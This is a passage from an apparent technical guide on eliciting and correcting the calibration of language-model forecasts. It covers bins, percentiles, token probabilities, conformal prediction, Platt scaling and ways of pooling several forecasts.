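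A prompt can ask for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles, which models sometimes give in the wrong order. One maker of a Metaculus bot reported success after making this switch. But the shape of the distribution then depends on the software that builds it from those two numbers. If a model expects 100 cases of a disease with a standard deviation of 80, a normal distribution puts 11% of the probability below zero. The prompt also has to specify the standard deviation of the forecast error, since a model could instead give the spread of past values.

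### Probabilities over bins

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole scale of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each, adding up to 100%. In one experiment, 103 people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Their 90% intervals contained the true temperature 74% of the time, whether they named a range or gave the 5% and 95% quantiles separately. Intervals built from their bin probabilities contained it 88% of the time.

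The researchers built each interval by starting with the most probable bin and repeatedly adding the more probable of the two bins next to the interval. When a whole bin would take the total past 90%, they added only enough of it to reach 90%. Suppose someone gives 8% to temperatures in the 40s, 23% to the 50s, 48% to the 60s and 21% to the 70s. The interval includes all of the 50s and 60s, which total 71%, and about nine tenths of the 70s.

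Bins don't always remove overprecision. In another experiment, 334 people estimated when 20th-century American presidents were first elected. The intervals built from bins were twice as wide as the ones people gave directly (36 years against 18). Coverage was 77% instead of 54%, still well short of the 90% target.

The size of the bins also affects the width of the distribution. When Haran and colleagues divided a temperature scale into twice as many bins, each half as wide, people gave some probability to only about 1.5 times as many bins, so their distributions were about a quarter narrower.

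In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons suspected that bins widen intervals artificially, because people feel obliged to put some probability in every bin. In ten studies, they had people make a best guess, asked some of them to build a distribution over bins, and then asked everyone how likely the guess was to be close. In a study of American football scores, people put the chance that their guess was within five points at 61% on average, but only 38% of guesses were that close. Building a distribution raised that stated chance by about four percentage points compared with only making a guess. Across the ten studies, building a distribution usually increased confidence and never significantly reduced it.

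Yet the 90% intervals implied by these distributions were usually wider than the intervals people gave directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because the tasks measure different parts of the distribution. Someone can put 75% on the three bins around the best guess, which shows confidence that the guess is close, and spread the rest thinly over distant bins, which makes the 90% interval wide. In two basketball studies, more than 60% of the people who first marked which bins were possible later gave probability to bins they hadn't marked.

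If the distribution itself is the forecast, better coverage is a real gain, even if it comes from the layout of the question. But a forecaster who wants the probability of a particular range should add up the probabilities of the bins in that range instead of asking the model afterwards how sure it is.

The prompt needs to require that probabilities add up to 100%, because a language model's separate confidences in four answer options can total far more. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes tests in which asking for a distribution over possible answers reduced calibration error on several sets of questions, with larger gains for smaller models. Mathematics was an exception. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) suggests that step-by-step reasoning towards one answer leaves little room for alternatives. If so, the same may happen when a model calculates a forecast step by step.

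### Asking what is missing

Bins show people unlikely outcomes but not how those outcomes could happen. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked participants to write down two missing pieces of information that would help them choose an answer before they rated their confidence in it. For a question about which of four cars had the largest engine, one could be "I don't know what a CX-5 is".

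On questions with four options, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 23.5 percentage points without this prompt and 15.5 with it. On two-option questions drawn at random from a large pool, the gap fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. The prompt helped mostly on subjects where people had been overconfident, reducing the gap there from 15.3 points to 6.8. It had no significant effect on the other subjects, though the difference in effect between the two kinds of subject was only marginally significant. Asking for reasons another option might be correct had less consistent effects.

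Walters and colleagues tested the prompt on multiple-choice questions and suggested trying it on intervals, but didn't test that. A related study of intervals, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, had discouraging results. People estimated quantities twice, using various strategies for the second estimate, including considering the opposite. Their second set of 90% intervals contained the true value only 31% to 35% of the time, with almost no difference between strategies.

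A forecaster could adapt the prompt for a model by asking it to list the facts it lacks and state how far each could move the answer before it writes percentiles. This is more specific than the reminder that a trend "may or may not continue", which didn't solve the problem in the study by Merrill and colleagues. But people can list only the unknowns they recognize as relevant, and a model may have no sign that something is missing. The forecaster should compare coverage as well as width, with and without the prompt, on questions with known outcomes.

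### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

A forecaster can ask a model for one number many times and use the spread of the answers, instead of asking for a distribution. Merrill and colleagues did this to compare versions of Llama, drawing ten continuations of each series with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9. Both settings trim the tails during sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

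Ten answers are also too few for a 90% interval. Even if they come from the right distribution, their full range covers only 82% of outcomes, for the same reason that the range of four remembered cities covers only 60%. The full range needs 19 answers to reach 90% coverage.

The spread of repeated samples measures how much a model's answers vary, which can be much less than its typical error. If the model keeps repeating the same wrong figure, more samples can't help. *Hearsay or Fact?* uses a variant that takes less compute, requesting five estimates in one response. It doesn't require the estimates to differ, because that could create an artificial spread, so they may be nearly identical.

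Sampling several forecasts from a model can produce a useful distribution. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models scored better on CRPS than three specialized time-series models, with ten sampled forecasts per case. The language models could read text that came with the data, while the specialized models used only the numbers. The result is good evidence that the language models' forecasts were accurate, but weaker evidence that their distributions were wide enough.

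Token probabilities can give a distribution from a single run. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer with only a whole number, the exponent of a power of ten. They took the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Starting with the most probable number, they added numbers until their combined probability reached the requested confidence level, then used the smallest and largest as the bounds of the interval.

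| Requested level | Coverage, written interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, written interval | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Lower scores are better, so the method made the 90% intervals worse overall despite their higher coverage, possibly because a single stray number can stretch an interval. If 12, 13 and 14 together have 85% of the probability and the next most likely number is 30, the 90% interval runs from 12 to 30.

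Reading token probabilities works here because one token can hold the whole answer. A silver deficit of 117.6 may take several tokens, and the first might be "1", which could also begin 12 or 1,500. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) uses repeated sampling because next-token probabilities don't give the probability of a complete answer. If a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities also reflect only that line of reasoning, so they leave out how much the answer varies between lines of reasoning.

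Access is another obstacle. Epstein and colleagues could test only one company's model this way, because the other companies didn't reveal enough token probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the training that turns a model into an assistant may also make token probabilities less well calibrated, and the probabilities the model states in its answer can then be better calibrated.

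*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates the quantiles of a model's sampled answers from its internal activations, which requires full access to the model. This saves the compute needed for sampling, but it reproduces the model's own distribution, including any overprecision.

### From five percentiles to a full curve

Percentiles are a sensible default for numeric questions, because any model can write them and they don't impose a shape. But the software still has to fill in the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model gives these percentiles for the silver deficit, in millions of ounces:

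| 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 122 | 135 | 150 | 170 |

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to spread the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles. The 25% between 135 and 150 million ounces works out to about 1.7% per million, so the chance of a deficit below 140 million is about 58%. This method makes the density jump at each percentile. A smooth cumulative curve avoids the jumps, but an ordinary one can fall between two percentiles, which gives a range of outcomes negative probability. Monotone cubic interpolation prevents this.

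The tails matter more, because 20% of the probability lies outside the list. The table compares four ways to build the upper tail.

| Upper tail | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Chance of more than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the curve at the listed percentiles and rescale | 165 | 169 | 0 |
| Continue the last straight line | 177 | 182 | 0 |
| Normal tail through the last two percentiles | 182 | 204 | 1.4% |
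| Exponential tail through the last two percentiles | 185 | 220 | 2.5% |

If the software cuts off the curve at 110 and 170 and rescales what remains, it turns an 80% interval into a 100% interval. Its new 90% interval runs from 113 to 165, but according to the model's percentiles, the chance of an outcome in that range is only 72%. Even if those percentiles were perfectly calibrated, the cutoff would make the published 90% intervals miss nearly three times as often as they should.

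Continuing the straight line gives a reasonable 95% quantile but assigns zero probability to any deficit above 183. Asking the model for a 99% quantile may not fix this, since GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals covered hardly more outcomes than its 90% intervals. Past errors, including those from turbulent periods, are usually a better guide to the tail.

Some quantities have a real limit. A share price can't fall below zero, so its lower tail has to stop there, and building the curve on logarithms makes sure it does. In other cases, only the scale on the question form is limited. If the scale ends at 200 but the deficit can be higher, the exponential tail puts 2.5% beyond the end, and the software has to report that probability instead of rescaling it away. Open-ended bins need a similar decision about their width. Haran and colleagues treated "110°F or above" as ten degrees wide when it fell within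 someone's interval.

Counts can only be whole numbers. If the same percentiles described how many aircraft a company will deliver, 140 would get the curve's probability between 139.5 and 140.5, or about 1.7%. Percentiles of small counts often repeat. If the 25th and 50th percentiles for the number of interest-rate cuts are both 1, the probability of exactly one cut is more than a quarter, so a spike there is correct. But if a model gives 135 as both the 50th and 75th percentiles of the silver deficit, it has probably rounded, and the software should spread that probability over nearby values.

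A tester can also score the percentiles without building a curve. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) approximates the CRPS as

$$\text{CRPS} \approx 2\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k,$$

where ρ<sub>k</sub> is the distance from the outcome to quantile k, multiplied by the quantile's level if the outcome is above it and by one minus the level if the outcome is below it. The weight w<sub>k</sub> is half the distance between the levels on either side, or half the distance to the only neighbour for the first and last quantiles. For the recorded deficit of 117.6, the five percentiles score about 9.8 million ounces. This is convenient, but it doesn't test the tails.

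### Training against a proper score

Training can change the probabilities a model gives. If a developer rewards only correct answers, a correct guess earns the same whether the model stated 51% or 99% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². A model could avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its reward would be zero. It maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

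Training forecasting models with proper scores on resolved questions has improved their calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions reduced a model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.185 to 0.128. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scores as rewards and tested the models on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a lower calibration error than the original, and the version trained on the log score had the lowest. The trained models also used low probabilities much more often, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards "yes". In *Future-as-Label* (2026), training with the log score improved forecasts more than taking the median of repeated answers did.

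Details of the reward can make it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that setting a minimum probability does this to a log score, as happened in the US flu contest.

All of these gains are for single probabilities, so they don't show that training makes numeric intervals wide enough. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closer. It trains a model to predict how much faster a rewritten program will run on a graphics chip, as probabilities over eight ordered bins. The reward combines a term for picking the right bin with either a Brier score or the CRPS. If the true result is in bin 3, the CRPS penalty is one seventh of a point for putting 100% on bin 4 and five sevenths for putting it on bin 8. The Brier penalty is the same for both. The training data include only programs that ran successfully, so the probabilities don't account for the chance that a program fails to run.

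The CRPS suits ordered outcomes, but it penalizes overprecision only lightly, so a developer who mainly wants to reduce overprecision should also track coverage or use the interval score.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing this kind of training with a simple correction to the untrained model's forecasts, using the same data and compute for both. Otherwise, training may get credit for removing an error that the correction could have fixed.

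## How to correct width from past outcomes

The simple correction that training has to beat is recalibration, which adjusts new forecasts by a rule learned from how earlier ones turned out. It needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes, so it works even on a model that the user can't retrain. For numerical forecasts there are three main versions:

| Correction | Past questions needed | Suits |
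|---|---|---|
| One widening factor | About 20 | Well-centred forecasts that are too narrow by a similar factor at every level |
| Quantile remapping | About 200 | Whole distributions whose middle and tails need different corrections |
| Conformal prediction | At least 9 for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval | Intervals at a fixed level, when coverage matters most |

### One widening factor

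The simplest correction is to multiply the distance from the median to each bound by the same number. A factor of 2 turns Ines's interval for the silver deficit, 120 to 150 million ounces, into Tom's, 105 to 165. A lopsided forecast stays lopsided under this correction. For example, if the median is 135 and the 10% and 90% quantiles are 110 and 170, a factor of 1.4 moves the quantiles to 100 and 184.

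A forecaster can work out the factor from coverage, but coverage records only whether each outcome fell inside the interval. The size of the errors contains more information. Let m be the central estimate, y the outcome and s the stated standard deviation, which for a normal 90% interval is the width divided by 3.29. Over n past questions, the factor is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - m_i}{s_i}\right)^2}.$$

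If errors are normally distributed, the standard error of k is about 16% of k after 20 questions and 7% after 100. Squaring makes the formula sensitive to a single huge error, so the forecaster should check for unit mistakes first. A forecaster with no record could start with the factors of 1.3 to 1.9 implied by Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions, and replace them as outcomes come in.

For probabilities over bins or answer options, the equivalent of a widening factor is a temperature T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. At T = 1.5, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become 59%, 25% and 16%. Epstein and colleagues describe this correction for token probabilities, with T chosen to give the best average interval score on a set of training questions.

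A single factor works badly when only some of the forecasts are too narrow. Suppose a bot has current data on 80% of its questions and gives those forecasts the right width. On the other 20% its data are stale, and its errors are three times as large as its stated standard deviations imply. Raising the coverage of its 90% intervals to 90% takes a factor of 1.44, which has these effects:

| Nominal level | Coverage before | Coverage after |
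|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 59% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 96% |

The 50% intervals are now too wide and the 99% intervals are still too narrow. This may have happened to the bot maker who inflated standard deviations and got worse calibration in the tails, though the maker didn't say whether the tails ended up too fat or too thin. The same person told Metaculus that temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions seemed to take too much probability away from the true outcomes. If a bot can detect which of its data are stale, it would do better to widen only the forecasts that rely on those data.

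### Remapping the quantiles

A remapping corrects each part of the distribution separately. Let G(p) be the share of past outcomes that fell at or below the model's p quantile. If G(0.90) is 0.83, what the model calls its 90% quantile has really been an 83% quantile. To publish a true 90% quantile, the software looks for the level at which G equals 0.90 and uses the model's quantile for that level. In terms of the cumulative distribution function F, the corrected forecast is

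$$F_{\text{new}}(y) = G(F(y)).$$

Suppose a model has answered 200 similar questions, with the record in the bottom row:

| Model's quantile | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver forecast (millions of ounces) | 110 | 122 | 135 | 150 | 170 |
| Share of past outcomes below it | 18% | 31% | 52% | 71% | 83% |

The corrected 25% quantile lies between 110 and 122, because past outcomes fell below the corresponding forecast quantiles 18% and 31% of the time. Interpolating gives about 116. The same method gives a corrected median of 134 and a corrected 75% quantile of 157. The 50% interval widens from 28 million ounces to about 40 million.

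The method can also correct bias. If a model's past medians were usually too high, most outcomes fell below them, and the remapping lowers the new median.

Remapping works less well in the tails. The five quantiles above can't supply a corrected 10% or 90% quantile, because too many outcomes fell below the lowest or above the highest. Asking for more extreme quantiles helps only a little. Ines's standard deviation is half what it should be, so her correct 95% quantile is the value she would call her 99.95% quantile, and no realistic record is long enough to test a model's 99.95% quantiles. For a model that needs a factor of 1.3, the correct 95% quantile is the one it calls 98.4%, which is more manageable. Sampling error is also a problem. Out of 200 outcomes, ten should fall above the 95% quantile, but chance alone could make the count anything from about 4 to 16. A sensible compromise is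 to remap the middle of the distribution and take the tails from past errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction ranks past misses and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The version that Epstein and colleagues used on language models has five steps:

1. Collect n past questions that played no part in choosing the model or the prompt. For each, note the model's interval, from L to U, and the outcome y.
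2. Compute a miss score, s = max(L − y, y − U). This is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a target level of 1 − α, find the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. Publish the interval from L − q to U + q for the new question.

With 19 past questions and a 90% target, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Suppose 12 of Ines's last 19 intervals contained the outcome, and the other seven missed by 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 12 and 21 million ounces. The 12 successes have the lowest scores, so the 18th smallest score is 12. Ines therefore widens her new interval by 12 at each end, from 120–150 to 108–162, and it now contains the recorded deficit of 117.6.

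The rule works for the same reason that the range of four remembered cities covers only 60% of new ones. If the new question is no different from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 old scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old score, in which case the widened interval contains the outcome.

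| Target level | Fewest past questions | Rank with 19 questions | Rank with 99 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16th | 80th |
| 90% | 9 | 18th | 90th |
| 95% | 19 | 19th | 95th |
| 99% | 99 | none | 99th |

For a 99% target and 19 questions, the formula sets the width by the 20th smallest score. There are only 19 scores, so only an infinitely wide interval would have the guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average over all the records the forecaster might have had. A lucky run of small misses gives a correction that is too small. With 19 past questions, the true coverage of the corrected "90%" intervals has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 99, the standard deviation is 3 points.

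#### Questions on different scales

Adding the same q to every interval makes sense only if the questions have similar units and sizes. If half the past questions were about inflation rates and half about city populations, the largest scores would all come from populations, and q might be 200,000. An inflation forecast of 2% to 4% would then become −199,998% to 200,004%. Coverage would be 100% on inflation and 80% on populations, so the guarantee of 90% on average would hold even though the inflation intervals were too wide to be useful.

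For positive quantities, the forecaster can take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before computing scores. A q of 0.2 then divides every lower bound by 1.22 and multiplies every upper bound by 1.22. Ines's interval becomes 98 to 183 million ounces, and GPT-5.1's range for the population of Montreal widens from 4.52 to 4.96 million to 3.7 to 6.1 million. The Montreal result shows a weakness of the method, which applies the same proportional correction to a large city's population as to a volatile commodity, even though such populations rarely change by a fifth in two years.

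A relative score divides each miss by the width of the model's interval. Ines missed by 2.4 with an interval 30 wide, so her relative score is 0.08. If q is 0.4, each bound moves outwards by 40% of the width, and every interval becomes 1.8 times as wide. This works in any unit and for quantities that can be negative. It also preserves the ratios between the model's interval widths, which can indicate which questions are harder. Qin and Andriushchenko's models did give wider intervals when their estimates were worse. But a relative score is undefined when a model gives the same number for both bounds, as the FermiEval instructions allowed.

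#### Which past questions count

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that before anyone sees the scores, every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. A forecaster breaks this condition by calibrating on one-month forecasts and then issuing one-year forecasts. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) presents software that keeps a separate record of errors for each horizon. The software accepts central forecasts from any source and updates the corrections as outcomes arrive, without changing intervals already issued.

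Replacing the model also breaks the condition, because the old model's misses may be larger or smaller than the new one's. Running the new model on the old questions avoids this problem, but their answers may have been in its training data. If it learned the answers to half of the questions and its intervals always contain those answers, the rank that covers 90% of all the past questions covers only 80% of the ones it had to forecast. Its intervals will then miss on new questions twice as often as intended. A smaller set of questions that resolved after the model's training ended is better than a large contaminated one.

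Forecasters can't wait to build a record for a single slow quantity. Collecting 19 annual silver deficits, for example, takes 19 years. They have to pool silver with other metals and other annual figures, which makes relative scores or logarithms necessary and exchangeability harder to defend.

#### Average coverage and the case at hand

Even when exchangeability holds, the guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all questions, so the interval for a particular question may have a higher or lower chance of containing the outcome. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a neural network's intervals for British day-ahead prices in 2025. The correction shifted the bounds by the same amounts for every hour, regardless of the conditions the network forecast. The corrected 90% intervals covered 91.2% of all prices, but only 51.2%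 of prices above £150 per megawatt-hour and 11.5% of those above £200.

Sorting by the outcome exaggerates this failure, but someone who buys electricity mainly in tight markets still can't rely on the overall 91.2%.

A forecaster can improve coverage for particular kinds of question by calibrating each kind separately. Forecasts in the news test, for example, could be grouped by number of searches, since a single correction would be too large after one search and too small after five. But each group needs its own record, and eight past questions in each of a dozen groups are too few to support a 90% interval for any group.

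#### When conditions change

If forecast errors grow or shrink over time, recent outcomes are a better guide to the right width than old ones, so a rolling correction uses only the latest outcomes. In the electricity study, a fixed correction raised coverage of the 80% intervals to 84.8%, while a rolling correction widened them less and brought coverage to 80.1%.

Another adaptive method adjusts q after every outcome. For a 90% target, the forecaster chooses a step size η, raises q by 0.9η after each miss and lowers it by 0.1η after each success. Nine successes exactly offset one miss. After T questions with M misses, q has changed by η(M − 0.1T), so the share of misses is

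$$\frac{M}{T} = 0.1 + \frac{q_T - q_0}{\eta T}.$$

As long as q stays within some limits, the last term shrinks towards zero and the long-run share of misses approaches 10%, even if the outcomes aren't exchangeable. With a step of 2 million ounces, if q rises by 10 million ounces over 100 questions, there were 15 misses instead of 10.

The method responds to a change only after outcomes fall outside its intervals, so the intervals are too narrow at the start of a crisis and too wide for some time afterwards. It also needs quick feedback. A forecaster who issues monthly forecasts for a year ahead will have issued 12 before the first outcome arrives, all with the same q.

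### Results with language models

On FermiEval, the test with order-of-magnitude questions, conformal prediction brought all the models close to their stated coverage. A fixed addition works there because the answers are powers of ten, so adding 2 to an exponent multiplies the bound by 100. The interval scores, averaged over three small models, also improved at every level:

| Level | Interval score before | Interval score after | Reduction |
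|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction reported in the abstract of Epstein and colleagues' paper matches the result at the 99% level for GPT-4o-mini alone. The gain is largest at that level because the penalty is 200 points for each order of magnitude outside the interval, compared with 20 at the 90% level.

The correction improved the forecasts, but they were still poor. A score of 21.9 means that the width and the penalty together averaged almost 22 orders of magnitude. The correction made the intervals reflect the models' lack of knowledge. The percentages may not apply to a current model's forecasts of next year, because the models tested were small and are now old, and the questions were about existing facts.

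Hobor and colleagues tested models whose uncorrected intervals contained the true value for 9% to 44% of population statistics. They scored each interval by dividing the distance between the estimate and the true value by the interval's width, then used a quantile of these relative scores as a single multiplier for all new intervals. Coverage rose to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

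Each of those corrections used very little data. Each dataset had 100 questions, and 30% of a model's valid answers went into calibration, so no group had more than about 30 calibration questions. With a 95% target and 19 to 38 calibration questions, the method uses the largest score, so the single worst miss set the width of every corrected interval in its group. The researchers flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration questions as insufficient, but a 95% target needs at least 19.

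Their method also centres the corrected interval on the model's estimate, which makes the interval wider than necessary when the estimate is biased, as many of the health estimates were. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have some condition, with an interval from 15% to 21%, and the true value is 40%. A multiplier just large enough for the interval to include the true value stretches it to −4% to 40%, and most of the width added on the left is unnecessary.

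Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction adjusts the output of an existing forecaster and doesn't test whether a model can produce good intervals itself. A developer comparing models should look at how often their uncorrected intervals contain the outcome. A user who only needs a sound interval can use the corrected one, as long as the correction was fitted to the same model.

### Correcting yes-or-no forecasts

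Platt scaling does for probabilities what the first two corrections do for intervals. It works on the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$\text{logit}\,p' = a + b\,\text{logit}\,p.$$

A slope b below 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from 50%, which is called extremizing. The constant a moves all probabilities in the same direction, so a negative a corrects a bias towards "yes".

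| Original probability | a = 0, b = 0.7 | a = 0, b = 1.5 | a = −0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 27% | 11% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 73% | 89% | 71% |
| 95% | 89% | 99% | 92% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.9% | 98% |

The forecaster chooses the a and b that give the best average log score on past questions. A precise estimate of b takes many questions. If forecasts are spread evenly over 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% (or the same distances below 50%), the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.2 after 100 questions. An estimate of 0.7 would then be compatible with true values from 0.3 to 1.1, including 1, which means no correction.

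When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Its summary doesn't give a and b, and very different values could have produced the 0.016 gain. For example, suppose a bot's forecasts are spread evenly over 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, and the corrected probabilities are calibrated. Then shrinking with b = 0.46, extremizing with b = 2.5, or cutting all the odds roughly in half with a = −0.76 would each improve the score by about 0.016. The bots' known bias towards "yes" makes the last correction more likely, but doesn't rule out the other two.

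Correcting only one side's forecasts can also distort a comparison. Metaculus describes a system whose Brier score on 177 questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 with Platt scaling, beating the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

#### Capping

A cap limits how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100%. If a cap reduces a bot's forecast from 99.9% to 98%, then on the log scale that Metaculus uses, it lowers the score by about 2 points if the event happens and raises it by about 300 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 such forecasts is wrong, and a bot that occasionally misreads a question can easily be wrong that often. The cap doesn't change a 95% forecast, even if the bot misread the question.

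Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, the correlation between capping and a bot's score was 0.48, and Metaculus called capping the strongest feature separating better winners from worse ones. Of the top 15, 47% capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the bottom half. In spring 2026 the correlation was −0.03, according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*.

The autumn figure compares only winners, while the spring figure covers surveyed bots with at least 100 scored questions, whether or not they won. Both samples were small, and a true correlation of about 0.2 could have produced either result. A cap helps only when an extreme forecast goes badly wrong, so its value could also vary a lot between seasons. The arithmetic is a stronger argument for capping than either correlation.

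#### Extremizing

Bots that extremized their forecasts in code tended to do worse in spring 2026, with a correlation of −0.30. This was not significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of features it tested (p = 0.055 before the correction). Makers of weaker bots may also have been more likely to try extremizing.

Bot makers report mixed results. One told Metaculus that their bot placed 20th in the autumn without extremizing and about 63rd in the spring with it. But they had also added crowd forecasts, new research tools and a rule that made the bot skip questions when it had found little research, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. Two others tried extremizing and abandoned it. A fourth kept it as an adjustable setting and reported a better season than before, and a fifth wrote only that "calibration worked".

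None of them published a fitted slope. Extremizing is the right correction when a bot's own record shows that events it puts at 80% happen about 90% of the time. If those events happen only 70% of the time, extremizing makes the forecasts worse. There is no particular reason to expect a fixed amount of extremizing to help one system because it helped another.

### Signs of overcorrection

The electricity forecasts hardly needed correction, because the network's raw 90% intervals already covered 89.5% of prices. The fixed correction raised coverage to 91.2% and the rolling one to 90.0%, but the average width grew by about 5% and the interval score got slightly worse, going from 51.2 to 51.3 with the fixed correction and 51.7 with the rolling one. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), conformal intervals for three simulated systems stayed within six percentage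 points of 90% coverage at every horizon, but on another system their coverage was too high across the whole simulated area.

Conformal prediction can also make intervals narrower, because q is negative when enough past outcomes fell well inside them. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) reports that the method corrected both weather forecasts that covered too few outcomes and forecasts that covered too many. The CRPS, which responds only weakly to width, hardly changed. A rule that can only widen intervals, such as a factor that the forecaster never lets fall below 1, can't correct intervals that it has made too wide.

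The most common cause of overcorrection with language models is probably keeping a correction factor after switching models. If a forecaster estimates a factor of 1.9 from DeepSeek v3.2's forecasts and then applies it to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which needed about 1.3, the "90%" intervals will cover about 98% of outcomes and be nearly 50% wider than they should be. Keeping the old factor after changing the prompt to ask for wider intervals also makes them too wide.

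Too few misses are the clearest sign that intervals are too wide, but detecting this takes many questions. Calibrated 90% intervals have a 12% chance of producing no misses in 20 questions, so a short record without misses is weak evidence. They would produce four or fewer misses in 100 questions only about 2% of the time. A histogram with a hump in the middle, or 50% intervals that contain two thirds of the outcomes, can reveal the problem sooner, because far more outcomes fall in the middle of the distribution than at its edges.

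The most direct way to check a correction is to score new forecasts with and without it, on questions not used to fit it. If the corrected intervals have better coverage but a worse interval score, as in the electricity study, they are wider than the outcomes justify, and the forecaster should reduce the correction.

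## How to combine several forecasts without losing their spread

Recalibration corrects one forecast at a time, but forecasters often have several because they run a model repeatedly or use different models. Averaging the central estimates is straightforward, but deciding how wide the combined forecast should be is harder, because the two standard ways of averaging the same distributions can give very different intervals.

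Suppose one forecast is normal with a centre of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a centre of 16 and the same standard deviation. The first method averages probabilities. For each possible outcome x, it takes the average of the probabilities that the two forecasts give to values at or below x:

$$F_{\text{mix}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}F_1(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}F_2(x).$$

The result is a mixture, also known as a linear opinion pool. The second method averages quantiles. The 5% quantiles of the two forecasts are 6.7 and 12.7, so the combined 5% quantile is 9.7. Averaging the quantiles at every other level in the same way gives the whole combined distribution.

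| | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 10 | 2 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| Second forecast | 16 | 2 | 12.7 to 19.3 |
| Mixture | 13 | 3.6 | 7.4 to 18.6 |
| Quantile average | 13 | 2 | 9.7 to 16.3 |

The mixture follows the rule for scenarios. Its variance is the average variance of the forecasts (4) plus the variance between their centres (9), so its standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6. The quantile average of normal forecasts is also normal, with the average centre and the average standard deviation, so the distance between the two forecasts' centres does not affect its width. Under the mixture, the quantile average's 90% interval has only a 56% chance of containing the outcome.

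The mixture also has two peaks, near 10 and 16, while the quantile average has only one, at 13.

### Which width is right

An identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use for probabilities also helps here. For forecasts with centres m<sub>i</sub>, average centre m̄ and outcome y,

$$(\bar{m} - y)^2 = \text{average of }(m_i - y)^2 - \text{average of }(m_i - \bar{m})^2.$$

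Let M be the members' average squared error over many questions, and D the average variance between their centres. The pooled centre has an average squared error of M − D, and the combined forecast's variance should match it. If every member has a variance of s², the quantile average also has a variance of s², and the mixture has a variance of s² + D. The quantile average therefore has the right variance when M = s² + D, and the mixture does when M = s² + 2D.

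If the members are calibrated, M equals s² and both pools are too wide, with the mixture the wider of the two. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, cite the general result that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. If the members are overprecise, M is larger than s² and the mixture's extra width can be about right.

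The table gives the coverage of pooled 90% intervals for two normal forecasts, each with a stated standard deviation of 2, assuming the pooled centre's errors are normal.

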